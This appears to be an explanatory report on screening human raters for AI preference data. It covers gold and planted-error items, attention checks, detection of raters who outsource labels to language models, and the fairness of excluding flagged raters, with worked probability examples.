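Many checks are easy to recognise. An instructed-response item contains a sentence that no real draft would include, and two clinic notes that differ by a single word look like a test. Position can also give a check away. Potato's example settings insert one every ten items, so a rater who spots two of them can predict the next. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* mixed in one gold item for every four ordinary ones, but shifted the positions so that workers couldn't anticipate them.

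Suppose a rater recognises eight in ten gold items, checks those against the transcript and gets 95 percent of them right, and guesses on everything else. The rater averages 86 percent on gold items but only 50 percent on ordinary pairs with an invented claim. Adding more gold items of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 86 percent more precise.

A project that logs activity can compare how raters handle gold items and ordinary ones. A rater who opens the transcript for 17 of 20 gold items but only 30 of 180 ordinary ones is probably treating the two kinds differently. A project can also have an expert check a few randomly chosen pairs after the rater has submitted them. The rater can't have recognised these as tests, because nobody had picked them yet. This works for factual claims, which the expert can check against the transcript, but much less well for matters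 of taste.

### Do raters do just enough to pass?

The largest experiment on whether raters' effort falls towards the pass mark found no sign that it does, although Liu and colleagues' model of gold items predicts it. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, had 1,134 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Each task had 58 yes-or-no questions, including three checks with obvious answers, such as whether "A very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. The software accepted or rejected each task according to the worker's score on their last 30 checks. Some workers had to reach 70 percent and others 96 percent, and about half of each group could see their current score and the pass mark.

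Workers who needed 70 percent averaged between 93 and 94 percent, and those who needed 96 percent averaged between 94 and 95, a difference that was not statistically significant. Workers who could see that 70 percent was enough still scored about 94.

Hata and colleagues' result may not carry over to preference annotation. In a similar task, experienced workers took about 3.4 seconds per question, so carelessness could save them only a second or two on each, whereas a rater who skips a 1,500-word transcript saves more than six minutes. The study also measured accuracy on the checks themselves, so a worker who was careful only on the checks would have looked as reliable as one who was careful throughout.

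The high pass mark drove people away. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96 percent, 200 stopped after their score fell below it. Many of them were probably competent. In a pilot study, the median worker was right 95.5 percent of the time. Over 30 checks, someone that accurate would fall below the mark about 39 percent of the time, because two ordinary slips are enough to miss it.

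Hata and colleagues found a different shortcut in two older datasets, where workers wrote descriptions of images or questions about them. A few workers began writing phrases so general that they suited almost any picture. The phrases were true, so they passed an accuracy check, but the workers' wording became noticeably less varied. The researchers estimated that about 7 percent of workers writing descriptions and 2 percent of those writing questions did this, although both figures depend on the cutoff they chose. A preference rater who is asked for a reason can do the same by writing "more complete and better organised", which fits many pairs. A project can count how often a rater repeats such a phrase.

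### Remembered answers and the size of the gold pool

Hata and colleagues made 11,290 different checks to stop workers from memorising them. Fewer than a tenth of the workers completed 50 tasks, and those who did saw 150 checks each. If the software drew the checks at random, about one would have been a repeat, compared with about 72 if the pool had held only 100 checks. The researchers didn't compare large and small pools, so the experiment doesn't show how much memorising the large pool prevented.

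Few teams could produce 11,290 planted-error items, since someone has to check each one line by line, but a team can calculate how many it needs. A rater who spends twelve minutes on a pair completes 200 pairs in a 40-hour week. If one pair in ten is gold, that rater sees 20 gold items a week, and a pool of 240 lasts twelve weeks without a repeat.

Repeating planted-error items removes their main advantage. If a rater who doesn't verify the responses remembers the answers to 60 percent of the items and guesses the rest, their expected score is 80 percent. Their chance of getting at least eight out of ten right is about 68 percent, compared with about 5 percent from guessing alone.

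*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* also cites research from 2018 on how workers can pool what they have seen of a small set of gold items. Sharing considerably shortens the useful life of a pool. If 50 raters each see 20 items drawn at random from a pool of 240 in a week, together they will have seen about 99 percent of it. Doubling the pool helps less than replacing items regularly, because even with 480 items they would together see about 88 percent in the first week.

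A project can also compare scores on old and new gold items. If a rater gets 95 percent right on items that have been in use for two months and 60 percent on items added this week, memory is a likely explanation. But the new items may be harder, so the project should check how new raters score on both sets.

Raters have legitimate reasons to talk to each other. Hata and colleagues note that workers use forums to share well-paid work, teach one another, review clients and give them feedback. A ban on all discussion would also stop raters from asking what an unclear instruction means. It is more practical to assume that they will talk and to replace the gold items accordingly.

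### Openly marked gold

A project can also tell raters which items were tests. With visible gold, the rater answers an item and learns only afterwards that it was gold, how well they did and what the right answer was.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around the faces in photographs. The 140 photographs contained 1 to 14 faces each. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely the worker's boxes overlapped the correct ones, and each missed face counted as 0.

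| Design | When gold items appeared | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No visible gold | Never | 73.7 |
| Start only, with warnings | A fixed number at the beginning | 75.5 |
| Regular, with warnings | One for every four ordinary items | 75.5 |
| Regular, with bonuses | One for every four ordinary items | 74.7 |
| Thinning out, with warnings | At growing intervals up to item 50, then one for every 19 ordinary items | 75.7 |
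| Improved | As in the thinning-out design, with an extra test after each failure | 79.3 |

The timing of gold items made little difference to average quality. However, quality fell as workers completed more images when gold items appeared only at the start or not at all, and held steady when they continued. The thinning-out design kept quality steady with about 11 gold items in the first 100, compared with 20 in the regular design.

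Hata and colleagues, by contrast, found that workers' accuracy barely changed over weeks or months, and their first five tasks predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. They suggest that projects can cut back on checks for workers who start well. The two results may differ because finding fourteen faces takes far more effort than answering a yes-or-no question about one image. Comparing drafts with a long transcript is also tiring, so a project would be wise to keep testing raters who passed the early checks.

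The improved design raised the score by 5.6 points over the baseline, but it combined several changes. A banner showed workers their current accuracy, good scores earned bonuses, and anyone who failed a gold item got another one immediately. The software blocked workers who failed three in a row and whose average was also too low, so some of the improvement may have come from removing poor workers earlier rather than from anyone working better. Workers took slightly less time per image than the baseline group, so the gain didn't come from spending longer on each image.

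The significance tests also compare individual pieces of work, but the baseline came from only 24 workers. Images by the same person reflect that person's habits, so the differences between designs are less certain than the tests suggest.

No experiment has applied visible gold to fluent fabrications, but it seems well suited to them. A rater who chooses the draft with the invented allergy line could see immediately that nobody mentions allergies in the transcript. This would give raters who don't verify claims an example of a problem they may never have realised polished drafts contain. The examples need variety, however. The researchers cite earlier work in which feedback biased workers towards the examples they had seen, so a rater whose feedback always concerned doses might learn to check only doses.

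However, each visible gold item reveals its answer, so a project has to replace these items more often than hidden ones. It also still needs some hidden gold to find out how raters work when they expect no feedback.

### Handing the task to a language model

When raters let a language model choose for them, the reward model learns the language model's preferences instead of people's. If ten raters use the same language model to judge the pair with the allergy line, and it doesn't detect that the line was invented, all ten choose draft A. The data then show perfect agreement among ten people, even though all ten labels came from one model.

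Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen at least one answer that they believed a language model had written. This figure doesn't show what share of the answers came from a model. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed such answers (60 percent), perhaps because they had run more studies.

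Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often a warning (21) or attention checks (19). Attention checks offer little protection here. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) found that current AI agents pass ordinary attention checks in a test survey.

Records of copying and pasting are more informative. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk answered a survey about drones with several open-ended questions, while software recorded typing, pasting and switches between windows. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use when someone repeatedly pasted in text from outside the survey or admitted to using AI. This standard flagged 8 percent of participants in the basic version on Prolific, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.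 A single copy or paste was weak evidence, because 31 percent of participants copied or pasted at least once.

The two groups also answered simple open-ended checks differently. When the survey asked for the shape of a red ball, 41 percent of suspected AI users wrote more than one word, compared with 6 percent of the others. However, Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, and they developed their rules from the same responses they then classified. Testing the rules on a separate set of responses with known authors would give a better idea of how many people they miss or wrongly flag.

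Only 67 percent of suspected AI users answered an ordinary comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the other participants, even though language models answer it easily. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. The platform could also explain the gap. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific, so any difference in quality between the two platforms would look like an effect of AI use. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some of them were working together.

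Fast completion is a doubtful sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 28 listed unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's experiment were, if anything, slower, taking a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others.

When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent still used AI. The estimate without blocking was 83.7 percent, but the drop is hard to interpret because blocking also removed the paste records that had identified most AI users. With pasting blocked, 29 percent of the answers were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to a question that asked for an explanation. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it.

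Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none, though this could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on AI agents that fill in surveys on their own. Xu and Malkin tested three such agents in February 2026. The agents completed the ordinary survey in 38 of 90 attempts, but only 7 of 90 when it asked for human answers. Commercial agents change quickly, so later versions may behave differently.

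Most of these signs come from written answers, but a preference label is just a click, so a rater can ask a model which draft is better without pasting anything into the form. Projects that also ask for a short reason have some text to examine, although a fluent reason may come from a model too.

Planted-error items can still help detect raters who copy a language model's choices, because models find some errors much more easily than others. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested, for example, did much worse on omissions than on other errors. Suppose a rater copies a model that is right on 85 percent of pairs with an invention and 55 percent of pairs with an omission. If passing a ten-item test takes eight correct answers, that rater would pass about 82 percent of the time when all the errors are inventions and about 10 percent of the time when all are omissions. Scoring inventions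 and omissions separately would show this gap. The gap isn't proof of AI use, since some people may also be worse at noticing omissions. It would also shrink with better models.

### What happens at data-labelling firms

Recent reporting suggests that AI use is common among the people who train commercial models, but gives no reliable figure. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of these projects involve rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. One contractor said that people lose their jobs for using AI "all the time". Another had used it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which recruits such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

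According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers look for AI use by judging the overall pattern of someone's work. They must not use automatic AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable, or use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. Velutharambath and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human from AI-assisted answers in crowdsourced text. Only five of the 44 researchers in their study had used a detector.

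Some firms also watch raters' screens. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in artificial intelligence) relays New Scientist interviews with people who had used chatbots to do AI-training work. One of them was later promoted to a job that included catching others. His firm's software took screenshots at random moments, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* describes similar monitoring on Outlier, a platform run by the data-labelling company Scale AI. Workers said the software tracked activity and took screenshots, while a source familiar with the company said it was meant to ensure accurate payment.

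Screenshots can show that a chatbot was open, but not what the rater used it for. Another person in the New Scientist interviews began by asking a model to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income over a mistake, and later ran everything through a model. A rater who uses a model to find the passage about allergies and then reads it may be checking more thoroughly than one who uses no model. A project that bans AI needs to specify whether the ban covers this kind of use.

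Some raters don't try to give useful answers. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. In the effort model, a random clicker has θ = 0 and only dilutes the data, while someone who reliably picks the worse response acts like a rater with θ = −1. On a pair where careful raters are right 90 percent of the time, this person is right 10 percent of the time, so one such rater cancels the average effect of one careful rater. But gold items easily catch deliberately bad choices, because someone who gets 10 percent of clear pairs right will almost never score eight out of ten.

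### Raters' complaints about the checks

Many raters who take shortcuts blame the terms of the work. One person New Scientist interviewed said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts instead of low pay and projects that end without warning. Eastern Eye reports similar complaints from workers on Outlier about inconsistent earnings and tasks that could disappear without notice. A worker quoted by AlgorithmWatch spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. Raters who expect the work to end soon have little reason to protect their record with the client.

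Workers also complain about unclear rules. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, covers problems including unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. Secrecy about checks can make the rules even less clear. The document for OpenAI's reviewers includes the instruction "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. But this leaves a wrongly accused evaluator with no specific evidence to answer.

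Many accusations of AI use could be wrong when few raters use AI. Suppose 8 percent of 1,000 raters use it, as in Xu and Malkin's basic survey on Prolific, and a reviewer correctly flags 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others. The reviewer flags 64 people who used AI and 46 who didn't, so about 42 percent of the accusations are wrong. If 83.7 percent of raters used AI, as the same rules suggested on Mechanical Turk, only about 1 percent of the accusations would be wrong.

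Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn about the ethics of penalising workers on unreliable signals. A rejection can lose a worker future tasks as well as the payment. Hata and colleagues, for instance, admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent. A worker with 200 approved tasks falls below that rate after 11 rejections, even if all 11 were mistakes.

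Hata and colleagues made an exception for workers whose score on their last 30 checks was too low: the software still accepted a task if the worker got all three of its checks right. A worker who had done badly could start earning again at once by being careful, without waiting for old mistakes to drop out of the average.

Hiding gold items makes wrong answers in the key harder for raters to challenge, because a careful rater who contradicts one loses the point without finding out why. Visible gold lets the rater see the recorded answer and object, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* recommends giving workers a way to flag faulty items. A project that uses hidden gold can look for items that its best raters keep getting "wrong", but someone should check the transcript before changing the answer. If most of those raters don't verify facts, they will also fail items with planted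 errors whose recorded answers are correct.

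## How should a project combine the checks and treat raters who fail?

Planted-error items catch both random clickers and raters who skip verification, but each one takes a lot of expert time to make. A project can save some of that time by first running checks that are easier to make, then using planted errors only on the raters who pass. A rater who fails a check should usually get a second test or more training before being removed, because many of the raters a check flags may be careful.

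### Five layers of checking

The clinic-note project would begin by training new raters on practice pairs. After judging each pair, they would see the right answer and the passage in the transcript that settles it. In *MULTIWORLDBENCH*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people compare videos from AI models that imitate the game Minecraft. Before starting, each person completed 30 practice comparisons covering every kind of judgement in the study and went over wrong or ambiguous answers with the researchers. After training like this, raters know that the job includes reading the transcript, even if some still ignore it.

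Practice can also help raters agree on which errors are serious. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about AI-generated graphic design, evaluators rated the hallucinations in each image as absent, minor or major. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 for one set of prompts and 0.17 for another. The most lenient evaluator marked major hallucinations in 3 percent of images and the strictest in 26 percent, a gap the paper attributes to different personal thresholds. Showing everyone the same examples of minor and major errors is probably a better remedy than removing the most lenient and strictest evaluators.

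A few attention checks come next, in the first days of real work. Six two-option checks, with one failure allowed, remove most raters who click at random and very few careful ones. Adding more checks does little for this project, because raters who skip verification pass them all.

Gold items and planted-error items continue for as long as the rater works. If one pair in ten is a test, the project could split a full-time rater's 20 weekly tests equally between clear gold pairs and planted errors, drawn from a pool it keeps renewing. After two weeks the rater has judged 20 planted errors, enough to apply a pass mark of 17. The planted errors should resemble mistakes that could hurt a patient, such as wrong doses, invented examinations and missing blood thinners. A wrong appointment date is easier to plant, but a rater who overlooks one may still be careful about doses.

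Finally, somebody reads a sample of the raters' written reasons alongside the transcript. This is slow, so it makes sense to do it only for raters who passed the earlier checks.

Each check also removes some careful raters by mistake. If four checks each remove 2 percent of careful raters, and the mistakes are independent, the project loses nearly 8 percent of them. The proposed order is based on the cost of each check and what it can detect, not on a trial of the whole sequence.

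### Community Alignment

The Community Alignment dataset combined several of these layers on a large scale. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) collected it in 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons. Annotators chose their favorite of four responses. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so they had less reason to rush than people paid per item.

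Every rater started with ten training tasks, each a conversation of several turns. Attention tests made up 9.4 percent of the tasks in this phase. In a test, only one of the four responses suited the prompt. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the other three might be a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The project removed anyone who failed two or more tests.

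It also checked queues, which were groups of 500 annotators who shared a country and a language. A queue could start the main work only after it had passed at least 85 percent of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85 percent of its written reasons as medium or high quality. The auditors' ratings were based on a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations.

In the main phase, annotators had to justify 28 percent of their annotations. The project removed people who repeatedly gave poor justifications, pasted them in, or seemed to have used AI to write them. In total, it removed more than 350 people, roughly one in ten participants, for failing several checks.

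The attention tests alone probably caught few individuals. Ten tasks at 9.4 percent works out at less than one test per person. If the software placed the tests at random, only about 24 percent of annotators would have seen two or more. A random clicker, who picks the right response one time in four, would have failed two tests about 15 percent of the time. (The chance would be higher if one multi-turn task contained several tests.)

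The group rule was lenient too. If careful annotators pass 99 percent of the tests and random clickers pass 25 percent, a queue of 500 can reach 85 percent with about 95 random clickers in it. The rule is better suited to finding a problem that affects everyone in a queue, such as confusing instructions. That fits the project's approach, since Zhang and colleagues say they focused mainly on giving annotators more guidance.

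### PrivacyAlign

In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of messages that AI agents had written on a user's behalf. In one pair, both messages gave a logistics officer a list of households that needed food rations, but one also included the households' medical details. Annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it left out anything useful, then chose the better message and explained why. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs, from 599 people.

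The interface rejected explanations of fewer than 12 words and required at least six words about each leak or omission. It showed a warning, which annotators could dismiss, if they tried to save a pair after less than 90 seconds or preferred the only message they had marked as leaking.

After submitting their answers, annotators saw an AI-written comparison of the two messages and could change their answers. The comparison listed the information in each message and the differences between the two, without judging what was private or relevant. Because annotators answered first, the AI couldn't influence their initial answers.

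In the clinic-note project, a comparison like this would show that draft A says "no known drug allergies" and draft B doesn't mention allergies. A careful rater who had overlooked the line might then look for it in the transcript, but a rater who doesn't verify claims might only conclude that B was incomplete. The project should keep the rater's answers from before and after the comparison, and use the earlier ones to judge how well the rater works without help.

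A language model then audited every explanation. It scored how specifically the explanation compared the two messages, from 1 to 5. It also checked whether the explanation matched the annotator's other answers, and checked each factual claim against the scenario and the messages. If the model flagged many of one person's explanations, the researchers reviewed them by hand. If they confirmed that the work was poor, they removed all of that person's annotations.

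This kind of audit can catch empty or invented reasons, but a rater who doesn't check the drafts against the transcript could still pass it, as with an open-ended attention check. For example, a rater might praise draft A for its allergy line and point out that draft B has none. That reason would probably score 4 under the audit's criteria because it compares specific content from both drafts and describes it correctly. The instructions also told the model to audit the annotator's work and not to decide the right answer. This protects people with unusual opinions, but it also lets well-argued mistakes through. For clinic notes, the auditor would have to compare each reason with the transcript.

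### Did the screening improve accuracy?

Neither project's results show that removing raters made the labels more accurate. Community Alignment did not aim for accuracy. Its instructions told annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and avoid being influenced by news articles or "other sources of information". That suits a study of people's values, but an annotator who followed the instructions would not look anything up. The account of the quality checks doesn't compare the labels of people who were removed with those of people who stayed.

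Tamber and colleagues compared their annotators' majority answers with their own careful labels on 30 pairs. Kappa was 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. Both figures are for the group after screening, and without matching figures for the unscreened group, we can't tell how much the screening helped.

The results for omissions also show a problem that screening can't solve. Two annotators agreed on whether a message omitted something 75.8 percent of the time, but chance alone would produce about 72 percent agreement, so kappa was only 0.12. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low value largely to how seldom annotators marked an omission. They also note that annotators never saw the records the agent had worked from and judged omissions mostly by what the other message contained. Even careful clinic-note raters would have the same problem without the transcript.

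To measure the benefit of screening, a project could keep the labels of the raters it removes. Experts would then check 500 randomly chosen labels from those raters and 500 from the raters who stayed. If about 80 percent of labels are right, samples of that size would usually reveal a difference of seven percentage points.

### Marking claims before choosing a draft

A rater can write a convincing reason without opening the transcript, so the clinic-note project could ask for evidence instead. The software splits both drafts into short claims, such as "takes 15 mg of codeine" or "no known drug allergies". The rater marks each claim as supported by the transcript, contradicted by it or absent from it, and highlights any passage that supports or contradicts the claim. The rater then lists any important facts that either draft leaves out, and chooses a draft with all these marks still on the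 screen.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* used a similar order. Annotators first highlighted passages they liked or disliked and gave a reason for each in a pop-up window. They then considered both responses, together with their marks, and chose between them.

Claim-by-claim marking lets the project observe a rater's fact-checking. A rater who marks the allergy line as supported has to highlight a passage, and no passage supports it. A rater could still skip the reading and mark every claim absent, so the project also needs some claims that it knows are supported. One might be "reacts to penicillin", where the only evidence is the patient's remark that penicillin once gave her a rash. The project can then score the share of unsupported claims the rater catches and the share of supported claims the rater wrongly rejects.

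Highlighted passages also make the work quicker to review. A 30-word passage takes less than ten seconds to read, while a 1,500-word transcript takes more than six minutes. A reviewer still has to read the whole transcript to confirm that a claim is absent, but most claims in a reasonable draft have some support.

Scoring should allow for imprecise highlighting. According to *Enoki* (2026), a paper on software for detecting hallucinations, annotators often mark a longer phrase that contains the error instead of only the unsupported words. The clinic-note project could accept any highlight that includes the decisive sentence, as long as it doesn't cover half the page.

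The rater's final choice may still contradict their marks. As in PrivacyAlign, the software could show a warning when a rater prefers the only draft they marked as containing an invented claim. The rater should be able to dismiss the warning, because the other draft may have a worse fault, such as leaving out warfarin.

### Cost, fatigue and reliance on AI

The main objection to claim-by-claim rating is the time it takes. If each draft contains 20 claims and each claim takes 15 seconds to mark, marking a pair takes ten minutes. With almost nine minutes of reading, the pair takes about 19 minutes instead of 12. In the study of text spans, marking likes and dislikes added only 36 seconds to a comparison, but noting a like or dislike is much quicker than finding evidence for a claim.

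The project could limit marking to claims that appear in only one draft or that could cause harm. It could also require full marking on only one pair in five, which would raise the average time to about 13 minutes. Raters might then check only the pairs that require marking. To discourage this, the software could sometimes ask for the marks after the rater submits a choice. A rater who picked draft A and then reports that its allergy line has no support probably didn't check the line before choosing.

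Raters may also get tired. Someone who has marked 35 claims in a row as supported may start clicking without reading, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Shorter sessions should help. Tamber and colleagues cut the workload to six pairs per person after small trials, but six pairs are too few to score a person reliably on planted errors. A project with long-term raters could spread the marking over the week and compare their accuracy at the start and end of each session.

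An AI aid can reduce raters' work, but they may accept its answers without checking them. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, for evaluating AI applications. The tool highlights claims and suggests a label for each. To reduce reliance on the AI, reviewers have to select a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. This is weak protection because they can see the suggestion and copy it.

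The tool's pilot involved eight testers and about 40 human-reviewed outputs. Five of the six people who answered a questionnaire said the tool made evaluation more efficient, but Tan and colleagues stress that they didn't test whether the evaluations were correct. They also warn that claim-level scoring is especially expensive with AI judges because it needs more model calls.

It is safer to hide the AI's suggestions until the rater has committed to an answer, as PrivacyAlign did with its comparison. A project can also occasionally show a wrong suggestion and count how often raters accept it. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested often missed omissions, so raters should look for omissions before they see any suggestions.

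### How many flagged raters are careful?

Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 raters are careless, and a check has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false exclusion rate of 5 percent. It flags 90 of the careless raters and 45 of the 900 careful ones, so a third of the 135 raters it flags are careful.

More generally, if b is the share of raters who are careless, s is the sensitivity and f is the false exclusion rate, then

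careful share of flagged raters = f(1 − b) / (sb + f(1 − b))

A larger share of flags are wrong when careless raters are rare, as with accusations of AI use. With the same check, 73 percent of flagged raters are actually careful if 2 percent of all raters are careless, and 11 percent are if 30 percent are careless. A project that has already removed most of its careless raters should therefore be slower to act on a new flag.

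Difficult planted errors can produce many false accusations even when bad raters are common. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 raters don't verify claims, and the other 700 are careful but choose the accurate draft only 80 percent of the time. A ten-item test with a pass mark of eight flags about 284 non-verifying raters and 226 careful ones, so 44 percent of those it flags are careful.

### Exclusion, lower weights, retraining or a second test

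The table compares ways of treating the 135 flagged raters. It assumes that everyone labels the same number of pairs, and that the second test has the same error rates as the original check, with errors independent of the original check's.

| Treatment | Careful raters removed | Careless raters' share of the remaining labels, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10% |
| Exclude all 135 | 45 | 1.2% |
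| Count their labels at half weight | 0 | 5.9% |
| Exclude those who also fail a second test | 2 | 2.1% |

The second test looks best, but its advantage depends on careful raters failing the two tests independently. A rater who failed because they misunderstood an instruction will probably fail a similar test for the same reason. If half of the 45 careful raters failed again, the project would remove about 22 of them. The second test should therefore use new items and a different kind of evidence, such as passages the rater highlights in the transcript. The project should also pay raters for the time it takes.

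Lower weights are useful when a project has doubts about some labels but too little evidence to remove anyone. Goyal and colleagues, for example, improved their combined labels by giving less weight to doubtful ones. But weights based on overall accuracy can leave fluent fabrications in place. If raters vote independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

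A careful rater who is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.9. A rater who doesn't verify claims might be right on 95 percent of ordinary pairs but only 15 percent of pairs with a fabrication. If one pair in ten contains a fabrication, this rater is right on 87 percent of all pairs and gets a weight of 1.9. Two such raters outvote the careful rater on the allergy line. To avoid this, the project would have to use the planted-error items to calculate separate weights for factual accuracy.

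Retraining makes sense when a rater passes the attention checks and ordinary gold items but misses planted errors. The rater is reading the drafts, but may not realise how much checking the task requires. A trainer can show them the errors they missed and the relevant passages, then test them on new items. Before blaming a rater who still fails, the project should check whether the time limit and pay allow for reading the transcript.

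A project can also replace doubtful labels without removing the rater. Xu and colleagues inspected a random 20 percent of each batch. If more than 10 percent of the inspected answers were wrong, they gave the whole batch to someone else to relabel. This doubles the cost of a bad batch, but it corrects the data immediately and leaves time to find out what went wrong.

Immediate exclusion is reasonable when the evidence is strong. A careful rater who is right on 95 percent of clear pairs will almost never get only 10 out of 20 right. If the logs also show that someone with that score never opens the transcript, another test would add little evidence. The project can still pay for work it discards, which reduces the harm to a rater excluded by mistake.

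### Second-language speakers and dissenters

One group can have a much higher false exclusion rate than the 5 percent average. Suppose 100 of the 900 careful raters work in a second language, and the check wrongly flags 25 of them and 20 of the other 800. The total is still 45, but the rate is 25 percent for second-language speakers and 2.5 percent for everyone else. A project should therefore calculate the rate separately for each language group.

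Audits of written reasons are particularly likely to penalise second-language speakers. In Community Alignment, 66 percent of comparisons were in languages other than English, but the task instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that managers could audit every region. Zhang and colleagues say the language requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education in countries where English isn't the main language.

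An Italian rater could understand the Italian responses and still write a thin explanation in English. If the rater wrote a better one in Italian and used AI to translate it, an auditor might suspect that AI had made the choice as well. Projects can avoid both problems by accepting reasons in the rater's own language, or by relying more on highlighted passages, which require no writing.

Difficulty with the software can also look like low effort. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation tool that they needed help by video call. Slow or incomplete work from someone struggling with the tool is a reason to offer help or improve the tool.

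Removing raters who disagree with the majority can exclude fact-checkers as well as people with legitimate minority opinions. Filtering raters can also change the results, as it changed some majority verdicts in PluriHarms. Disagreement is more useful for deciding which pairs to examine. Tamber and colleagues collected extra annotations when there was no clear majority. When raters disagree about a factual claim, the clinic-note project should have an expert read the transcript, even if there is only one dissenter, such as the fact-checker in the five-rater example.
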